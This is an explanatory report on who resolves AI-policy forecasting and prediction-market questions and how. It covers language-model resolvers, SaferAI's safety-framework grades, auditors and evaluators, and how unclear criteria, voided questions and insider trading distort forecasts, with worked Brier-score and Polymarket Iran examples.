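Metaculus and Kalshi decide outcomes in-house. Metaculus staff apply a question's criteria and can annul it if the criteria don't work. At Kalshi, an operations team checks each outcome against the sources named in the rules and passes unclear cases to an Outcome Review Committee, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

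When a platform's own staff settle a question, forecasters know who is responsible for the ruling, and staff can consider what the question was meant to measure. They can also ignore an obvious slip, such as the Kalshi rule that named OpenAI as the source for an Anthropic launch. A platform normally earns the same whichever answer is right, so it has less reason to favour one side than a token holder who has bet on the outcome. But the platform has a conflict of interest, because it judges questions it wrote. Staff who void a badly worded question are admitting a mistake, and traders usually have to complain to the organisation that wrote the question.

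Polymarket's staff used to settle disputes too. The company handed the job to UMA in early 2022, when it reached a settlement with the US regulator of derivatives markets. According to the Wall Street Journal, leaving decisions to UMA's scattered token holders helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation. Polymarket may therefore have chosen this design as much for legal reasons as out of any belief that token holders make good judges.

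Staff rulings are probably the better choice for most AI policy questions, which tend to have long rules and a purpose that matters. But Kalshi's staff see only what journalists see. If the answer depends on a test result inside OpenAI, they can only apply the default in the rules.

### Language models as judges

Staff time is expensive, and some researchers have tested whether language models could settle questions instead. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and UMA had later settled. Each model searched the web and answered each question three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 232 of the 259 markets (89.58%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88%, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, on 71%.

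The result may overstate the models' ability. The researchers told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but only the prompt enforced this, so a model could have found a news story reporting the ruling. Agreeing with UMA also doesn't necessarily mean a model was right. If the token holders misjudged a market, a model could match them only by making the same mistake.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules alone. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 57%, but it flagged only about a third of the disputed markets. GPT-4o scored 40%. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from later events, such as conflicting news reports, and that the clarity of the wording does not seem decisive.

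That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because the models may have missed relevant information in the text. Mahrous and Di Pietro's statistical model, which used features such as topic and source, did better. Given one disputed contract and one undisputed contract, it rated the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. But disputes are so rare that this helps little with any single contract. Checking the riskiest 5% of contracts would catch 27% of the disputes, yet about 98 of every 100 contracts checked would never be disputed. A platform could use such a score to choose which drafts an editor should read twice, but not to predict which ones will be disputed.

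Kota tested how well language models could resolve a broader set of 1,189 Kalshi questions, few of which are likely to have been controversial. Three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) were given the same search results. The best single model matched Kalshi's answer 82.42% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence matched it 83.43% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 59%.

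The vote added only one percentage point because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Three models that were each right 82% of the time and made independent mistakes would reach 91% by majority vote. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently. This is one reason for the members of a panel, human or not, to vote before seeing each other's votes.

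The models' accuracy also varied by subject, exceeding 92% on sports and finance but staying below 67% on questions about companies. That category is the closest to AI policy, but it had only 50 questions. Kota proposes accepting the models' answer only when all three agree with high confidence, and sending every other question to people. The models met this condition on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.87% of those. The overall figures imply that they were right on only about 71% of the rest. A platform could therefore automate about half of its work, but only the easier half.

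Newer models seem to do better. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models choose informative questions, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to resolve questions that other models had written. People checked about 20 questions from each of eight models and found that Sonnet's yes-or-no answer was right 96.9% of the time, and that both the answer and the date were right 92.6% of the time. The date matters for any question with a deadline, as the bitcoin market showed.

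None of these studies tested a language model judging a case in which its own developer was a party. If a question is about whether OpenAI followed its own framework, an OpenAI model is a poor choice to resolve it, even without evidence that such models favour their developer. A rule that relies on a language model should specify a fixed version of a model from a company with no stake in the answer, and specify who hears appeals.

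### Grading what companies have written

Some adjudicators judge the text of a safety framework instead of an event. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, include whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

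Researchers gave each criterion one of seven marks, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A commitment worded "we may consider" earned a lower mark than one worded "we will". The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally. One researcher made a first pass through three of the groups, another took the fourth, and two more checked the marks for consistency. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 marks, so outsiders can look up the basis for any mark they doubt.

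| Framework | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
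| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

The low scores partly reflect a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, so the companies could do a good deal better without inventing new provisions.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Anthropic comes first only because of its governance score. Across the other three groups of criteria, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising three of them from 25% to 50% would add just over one percentage point to a company's score, enough to close the gap between the two. The study acknowledges that reasonable graders could disagree about marks like these.

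Other graders rank the companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also considered what the companies do outside their frameworks. A question about whose safety policy is "rated best" therefore has to name the grader, the edition of the rubric and the column. The writer should also check for conflicts of interest. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

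The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, reviews eight companies without scoring them. It compares the dated frameworks of five with measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found no public framework for the other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and anyone can check this. It reports that xAI requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but that xAI hasn't tied this limit to any particular safeguard. An outsider might be able to tell that xAI had breached the limit and still not know what the company was supposed to do next.

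Both methods score documents, so a company can raise its score by editing a document. What a company does may also differ from what its document says. In an example from the SaferAI study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a careful company with a short framework will score badly. The scores also don't measure whether a rule is any good. A company gets credit for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model would reach it.

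The grades also go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. A score is good evidence of what a company had promised in writing on a certain date, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the company kept the promise.

### Adjudicators with access to the company

Judging conduct usually requires private evidence. The table sets two bodies that can get it beside three that work from public material.

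| Adjudicator | What it can see | Who pays it or has a stake | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA's token holders | Public evidence | Voters may have bets on the answer | Polymarket, which rarely does |
| Kalshi's staff | Public sources named in the rules | Kalshi, which also wrote the rules | Mainly Kalshi itself |
| SaferAI's graders | Published frameworks | SaferAI, which helped to write one of them | Nobody, but the reasoning is public |
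| METR, in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Interviews, internal data and scores of unreleased models | METR, which takes no payment for evaluations | Nobody, but Anthropic redacted evidence |
| European Commission | Documents and models that it demands | The EU's budget | The EU's courts |

The Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. But the Act protects the confidentiality of what the Commission learns, so a journalist can cite a fine or formal decision that the Commission announces, but not a reassuring reply that remains unpublished.

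American states have approached the problem through auditors. Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier developers. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency.

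Certification under SB 813 would have given outsiders a simple fact to cite, but if developers can choose among certifiers, each certifier has a commercial reason to be lenient. Registration under AB 1405 could help expose a bad auditor, but a register of auditors doesn't include what any of them found. For a forecaster, the most important clause in any audit law is the one on publication. Outsiders could use an auditor's published opinion on whether the developer followed its framework to settle many questions that they can't settle now, but they couldn't settle any from a confidential report to a regulator.

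The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The voluntary accord has no legal force, so nobody can compel a signatory to appoint a demanding auditor or publish the result. By the start of December, neither the accord nor the state measures seem to have produced a public audit of a frontier developer.

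Companies have made more progress with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to them in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match the commitment. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside groups, and METR's report on Anthropic shows that such work can produce findings outsiders can read and quote.

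Even evaluators with access don't always issue a ruling. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic decided whether it met the threshold, and METR didn't judge compliance in its review of Claude Opus 5.5 either. Evaluators have good reason to hold back, because ruling on a vague term can damage their credibility and perhaps lose them access to the company.

An evaluator could tell outsiders much more by publishing a short answer to a question agreed in advance, even when the evidence has to stay private. For example, METR and Anthropic might have agreed before the work began that METR would answer yes, no or unclear to "Has progress been at least twice as fast as in both comparison periods?" Anthropic could then redact the data but not the answer. Outsiders would still have to trust METR's answer, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

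## What unclear criteria do to forecasts

When a question's criteria are unclear, a forecaster who wants a good score has to predict both whether the event will happen and whether the resolver will say it did. A regulator who reads the forecast usually cares only about the event.

### Allowing for a mistaken ruling

Let p be the probability that the event happens. Let r be the chance that the resolver recognises it if it does, and f the chance that the resolver answers yes by mistake if it doesn't. A yes is either correct or mistaken, so the two probabilities add:

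P(yes) = p × r + (1 − p) × f

titotal used the same sum to show how an expert's forecast of the LEAP panel could differ from the expert's view of AI.

Suppose a question asks whether an AI model will play a major part in a successful attack on a power grid by a certain date, and a forecaster puts the chance at 5%. If the attack happens, there is an 80% chance that the resolver finds enough evidence of the model's role. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that the resolver counts some lesser incident. Then

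P(yes) = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135

The best forecast is 13.5%, and about 70% of that comes from mistaken yeses.

The cost of reporting 5% instead follows from the definition of the Brier score. If the chance of a yes is Q and the forecaster reports x, the expected score is

Q(1 − x)² + (1 − Q)x² = Q(1 − Q) + (Q − x)²

The last term is the penalty for reporting the wrong number, here (0.135 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.0072. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the score that adds the squared errors for yes and for no, which would double the penalty to 0.0145.

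The term Q(1 − Q) is the score that even a perfect forecaster should expect, and the unclear rule worsens it from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.135 × 0.865 ≈ 0.117. If two forecasters answered different questions, the difference between their scores therefore depends partly on how clearly those questions were written.

Unclear criteria distort forecasts of rare events most, because there are far more chances for a mistaken yes than for a correct one. The table keeps r at 80% and f at 10%.

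| Chance of the event | Best forecast | Share of yes rulings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 89% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |

Two forecasters who put the danger at 1% and 0.1% disagree by a factor of ten, but they should report almost the same number on a question with unclear criteria. Even a long series of such questions would provide very little evidence about which of them was right.

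A 10% chance of a mistaken yes is high for an ordinary question, since traders challenge only about 0.3% of Polymarket's contracts. But smaller error rates can also distort forecasts. The automatic resolver that Bosse and colleagues tested erred on an estimated 4.9% of questions. If it erred that often in both directions, the best forecast for an event with a 1% chance of happening would be 5.8%, and only about one in six yes resolutions would be correct.

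This problem is small for some catastrophes. People are unlikely to mistake anything else for the death of 10% of humanity, so f is close to zero. But f is larger for dangers with many near misses, such as "AI-enabled" attacks or "loss of control".

A reader can try to recover the forecaster's view of the event by reversing the formula:

p = (P(yes) − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose the published forecast is 13.5%, and the resolver has an 80% chance of ruling "yes" if the event happens (r). If the resolver has a 10% chance of ruling "yes" when the event doesn't happen (f), the forecast implies a 5% chance of the event. If f is 5%, the implied chance is about 11%, and if f is 12%, it is about 2%. A disagreement of seven percentage points about f therefore changes the implied chance about fivefold.

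### American troops in Iran

On 3 April 2026, enemy fire brought down an American F-15E over south-western Iran. Military Times' *Unregulated prediction market may endanger US national security, experts and lawmakers warn* (2026) reports that US forces rescued the pilot that day and the other crew member overnight on 4–5 April, with hundreds of special operations personnel supporting the second mission. Polymarket users had traded more than $200 million on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April.

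According to the copy of the rules on Struct, pilots who had been shot down did not count, but special operations forces and any deliberate entry on land for an operational purpose, including a humanitarian one, did. The rescuers therefore qualified. A trader disputed the proposed resolution of yes, but UMA's oracle confirmed it on 9 April.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, Nechepurenko (2026) presents this as a market that got the answer wrong because traders expected the rescue not to count. In his price table, yes falls from 26% on 3 April to 1.5% on 5 April and 0.1% on the day of the ruling. If those prices were right, anyone could have bought a yes share for a tenth of a cent that day and soon collected a dollar.

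Other records contradict the table. Struct lists trades in which yes cost 99.9 cents and no cost 0.1 cents. Fi's *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission* also put yes at 99.9% on 5 April. Fi is an automated trading assistant whose output carries a warning about mistakes, so this is weak evidence on its own, but Orrery's *US forces enter Iran by April 30?* also shows yes as the dominant price when the market closed. The table probably gives the price of no. That would mean yes rose from 74% to 83% and then to 98.5% as the rescues took place, which makes much more sense. Traders seem to have predicted the ruling well, because the rule dealt with special forces explicitly.

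The apparent mix-up also affects the preprint's main calculation. Nechepurenko estimates how much information reached traders early by dividing the price change before the event became public by the total change from opening to outcome. With an opening price of 25% and a price of 33.5% just before the event, the result is 0.085 ÷ 0.75, or 11%. If these were also prices for "no", then "yes" fell from 75% to 66.5% and the result is −34%, meaning the price had been moving away from the eventual answer.

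The same rescue would have produced a no under slightly different rules. Polymarket's 2025 version of the question, which Struct also lists, required regular troops to enter "for combat operations" and excluded special operations forces. *US Iran Polymarket Odds*, by Frances, describes a third market, on a US "invasion" by the end of 2026. It required an offensive aimed at taking control of Iranian territory, and one trader bought yes at 18% in October. A headline giving the odds of "US troops in Iran" could refer to any of these three markets.

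Traders had much more trouble in June with the market on a "permanent" peace deal, which Dina covered. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* reports that the rules excluded temporary agreements. Traders who had bet on yes cited statements calling the deal a permanent end to military operations, while their opponents pointed out that talks were continuing and parts of the arrangement lasted only 60 days. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reports that after the deadline, President Trump called the deal a "memorandum of understanding" and threatened to resume bombing if he didn't like it. Both sides could read the same reports, so by then the price was mainly a forecast of the ruling.

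The Block also reports that UMA ruled "no" in the earlier dispute over the bitcoin sale that Strategy disclosed after the deadline. In the formula's terms, the event happened but the resolver did not recognise it.

### AGI dates and definitions

People who agree completely about the future of AI can still give very different dates for AGI. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to outperform professionals in half of all office occupations at the start of 2030, and expects the ratio of mastered to unmastered occupations to double every year after that. The forecaster's date for AGI then depends on how many occupations the definition requires AI to master.

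| Share of office occupations required | Year of AGI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2030 |
| 90% | 2033 |
| 99% | 2036 |
| 99.999% | 2046 |

The growth rate is invented, but any forecast in which the last few occupations take longest will show the same pattern. The strictest definition adds 16 years to the forecast, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the technology stay the same.

LEAP's definition is near the strict end because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median year is 2050, but its experts may still expect AI to take over most office work before then, with a few occupations left.

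Definitions can also set different kinds of requirements. Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a short set of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its question on general AI includes a robotics test, in which the system must assemble a model car from instructions. LEAP's definition excludes physical work but requires the AI to be affordable and commercially available. Slow progress in robotics would therefore delay Metaculus's general AI but not LEAP's AGI. If a single office occupation proved hard to automate, that could delay LEAP's AGI without affecting Metaculus's general AI.

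A gap between Metaculus's dates and LEAP's would also partly reflect who answered, because anyone can forecast on Metaculus while LEAP invites its panellists. To measure the effect of the definition alone, the same people would have to give dates under each definition.

### Similar questions at different prices

If two platforms list the same question, their prices should be nearly equal. Otherwise a trader could buy yes on one and no on the other for less than a dollar in total and collect a dollar whatever the outcome.

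In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used language models to compare more than 100,000 events across ten platforms. About 6% had an equivalent or logically related market on another platform. Even in the most heavily traded cases, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from where they should have been, after accounting for trading costs.

They attribute these gaps to practical obstacles, not to disagreement about the events. A trader who holds yes on one platform and no on another can't offset the two positions, and has to leave the money in both until they resolve. Paying 97 cents for a certain dollar in six months returns only about 3%.

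This is plausible, but the model assumes that each market resolves according to its stated rules. Platforms can rule differently on the same event, as Polymarket and Kalshi did when Anthropic launched Fable. Someone who had bought yes on Kalshi and no on Polymarket would have lost both bets. A 3% chance of losing both cancels a three-cent profit, unless there is a similar chance of winning both. Some of the gap may therefore reflect doubt about the rulings.

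Even careful readers can miss a difference in the rules. Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket one at LaGuardia Airport. Neither the software nor the person checking its work classified this pair correctly. Gebele and Matthes found no other such case when they compared the stated criteria and, where available, the outcomes of markets they had matched. That is reassuring, but comparing outcomes reveals a difference between two rules only when the difference changes an answer.

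Anyone who finds different prices for what seems to be the same AI question should compare the markets' rules before concluding that one group of traders is better informed.

### Voided questions and track records

Forecasters normally get no score for a voided question. This can distort their track records, because voiding can remove more questions where the event happened than questions where it didn't. Bad wording often does no harm until something close to the event happens. For example, if nobody uses AI to attack a power grid, even a badly worded question about such attacks will clearly resolve as no. But if there is an attack and the evidence of AI's role is unclear, the resolver may have to void the question.

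Suppose Ana and Ben both answer 100 questions about AI incidents. Ana gives each a 10% chance and Ben gives each 5%. Ten of the incidents happen, as Ana expected, but it's unclear whether four of them meet the criteria, so the platform voids those questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score on all 100 questions | Brier score after voiding four |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (10%) | 0.0900 | 0.0600 |
| Ben (5%) | 0.0925 | 0.0588 |

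A lower score is better, so Ana should win, but Ben wins after the voiding. Ana also seems to have exaggerated the danger, because only 6 of the 96 remaining incidents happened. The bias can run the other way if the platform voids near misses that it should have resolved as no.

A partial remedy is to score the voided questions twice, once as yes and once as no. Ana leads if all four count as yes, but Ben leads if they all count as no, so this record can't show who forecast better.

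Researchers who study prediction markets face a similar problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measures how well market prices match outcomes, using 218,000 resolved Polymarket contracts. The study had to exclude unresolved contracts because they have no outcome to compare with the price, and many of them were probably still open. But its results can't show how markets perform on questions that nobody manages to settle, which are likely to be more common in AI policy than in sport.

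Unclear criteria can force researchers to exclude many markets from a study. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) examined markets connected with suspected insider trading and excluded 14 (43.8%) because their rules gave no clear way to date the event. Nechepurenko started with 18 markets on the Iran conflict and dropped any for which news sources disagreed about whether the event met the criteria. After he also removed markets with missing prices and other problems, only the market on troops entering Iran remained.

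Dai and colleagues took a different approach in CruxBench, which scores language models on how informative their questions are. A question that nobody can resolve scores zero, because dropping it would let a model benefit from writing vague questions. For example, if a model writes ten questions and only five can be resolved, with an average score of 0.04, its overall score is 0.02. Dropping the unresolvable questions would have left it at 0.04. The penalty makes sense because the model wrote the questions. A platform could judge its question writers the same way, but it would be unfair to penalise forecasters for somebody else's wording.

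In a prediction market, voiding can also distort the price while the question is still open. *Augur* (2015), the design paper for a market run on a blockchain, proposes that an invalid question pay the same amount for every outcome, or 50 cents a share on a yes-or-no question. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of being invalid, and the event has a 5% chance of happening if the question is valid. A yes share is then worth 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095 dollars, so reading the price as a probability gives almost twice the real chance. Gil notes that scammers profited from an old version of Augur by creating invalid questions. Refunding what each trader paid avoids this distortion, but traders still earn nothing for the time they spent on the question.

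### Who knows the answer early

The company concerned decides the answer to a declaration question, and some of its staff know that answer before anyone else. Suppose Larkfield's newest model has reached Level 3 and the company plans to announce this on 4 January. An employee who knows the plan can bet that Larkfield won't announce it by 31 December. If the bet lowers the price of yes, that price becomes a better forecast of the announcement, but outsiders may take the fall as a sign that the model is less capable than they had feared, when it has already reached Level 3.

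Prosecutors have already alleged this kind of trading in military markets. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. In April 2026, prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 from thirteen Polymarket trades. The charge is still an allegation, but it shows how someone with advance knowledge could profit from a question that everyone else had to guess at.

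Estimates of the total are less certain. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports that a firm found suspected insider accounts that had won 98% of their bets on the Iran war. The strength of that evidence depends on how the firm chose the accounts, because a high win rate would prove little if they were chosen partly for their profits. An academic method by Mitts and Ofir, which Nechepurenko reviews, treats profit as one sign of informed trading. Mitts and Ofir put the suspicious profits on Polymarket at about $143 million, which could include some profits from skill and luck.

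Some insiders at AI companies can change the answer as well as know it, whereas a sergeant probably can't postpone a military operation to win a bet. Someone who helps write a system card may be able to influence whether it says that a model "reached" a level or that the company is "treating" it as having reached it. That choice of wording could decide a market, even if it seems minor inside the company. Staff have less influence over the answers to fact questions, but they still see the test results first.

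People can also trade to influence those who read the prices. Matthew Motta, a public health researcher quoted in Military Times, points out that prices reflect what people think will happen, and that hostile governments could exploit readers who mistake them for the real likelihood. This may be hard to keep up in a busy market. Frances reports that after one trader spent about $16,000 on the Iran invasion market, the price moved against that trader. In a market on a clause in a safety framework, with few traders to push the price back, a smaller sum might make it look as if a company was about to cross a threshold.

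### Remedies and their costs

A question writer can publish a declaration question and a fact question as a pair. Suppose forecasters give a 40% chance that Larkfield will have a Level 3 model by the end of 2027, but only a 26% chance that it will have announced one. These forecasts imply at least a 14% chance that Larkfield will have such a model and won't have announced it. The chance could be higher, because some of the 26% may come from precautionary announcements about models that never reached the level. A regulator would learn more from the gap between the two forecasts than from either one alone.

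The drawback is that the fact question may never resolve. The writer could allow an extra year or two for evidence, such as an outside evaluator's report, but if none appears, the forecasters who worked hardest on the question earn nothing. If the writer leaves it unscored instead, people may put less effort into it. Many readers will also see only one of the two numbers, because headlines rarely have room for both.

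Another remedy, suggested by Gil, is to add a second question on whether the first will prove unresolvable. Gil notes that Augur lets traders buy a contract that pays if the question is invalid. People can see a high price for that contract as a sign of bad wording before they spend time on the question, and whoever finds the flaw can profit. But in its simplest form this doubles the number of questions, and someone could write a flawed question on purpose and bet that it will be ruled invalid.

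Forecasters could also estimate r and f directly, but those estimates are hard to check. A forecast of what the resolver will do if a catastrophe happens can be scored only if the catastrophe happens. A platform could instead publish how its resolvers have ruled on past near misses, which would help with f but not with r.

For a disputed concept such as AGI, a survey can ask the same people for a date under each of several definitions. If the dates are all within two years of one another, the choice of definition hardly matters. If they are 16 years apart, "AGI by 2035" means little without the definition. Adding definitions makes a survey longer and lets people quote whichever date supports their argument. Averaging the dates doesn't help, because the average doesn't correspond to any particular definition.

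Sometimes a writer discovers a flaw in a question only after people have started to forecast. Changing the wording is unfair to those who relied on the original, while voiding the question wastes their work. Gil describes a compromise in which the platform closes the old question to new forecasts, later scores it under the old wording, and opens a new question with better wording. Existing forecasts keep their meaning, but forecasters can no longer update them. Polymarket could have done this with its Mythos market if someone had noticed the problem with the name before 9 June. Once Fable was public, forecasters would have had little left to predict in a new question about the same launch.
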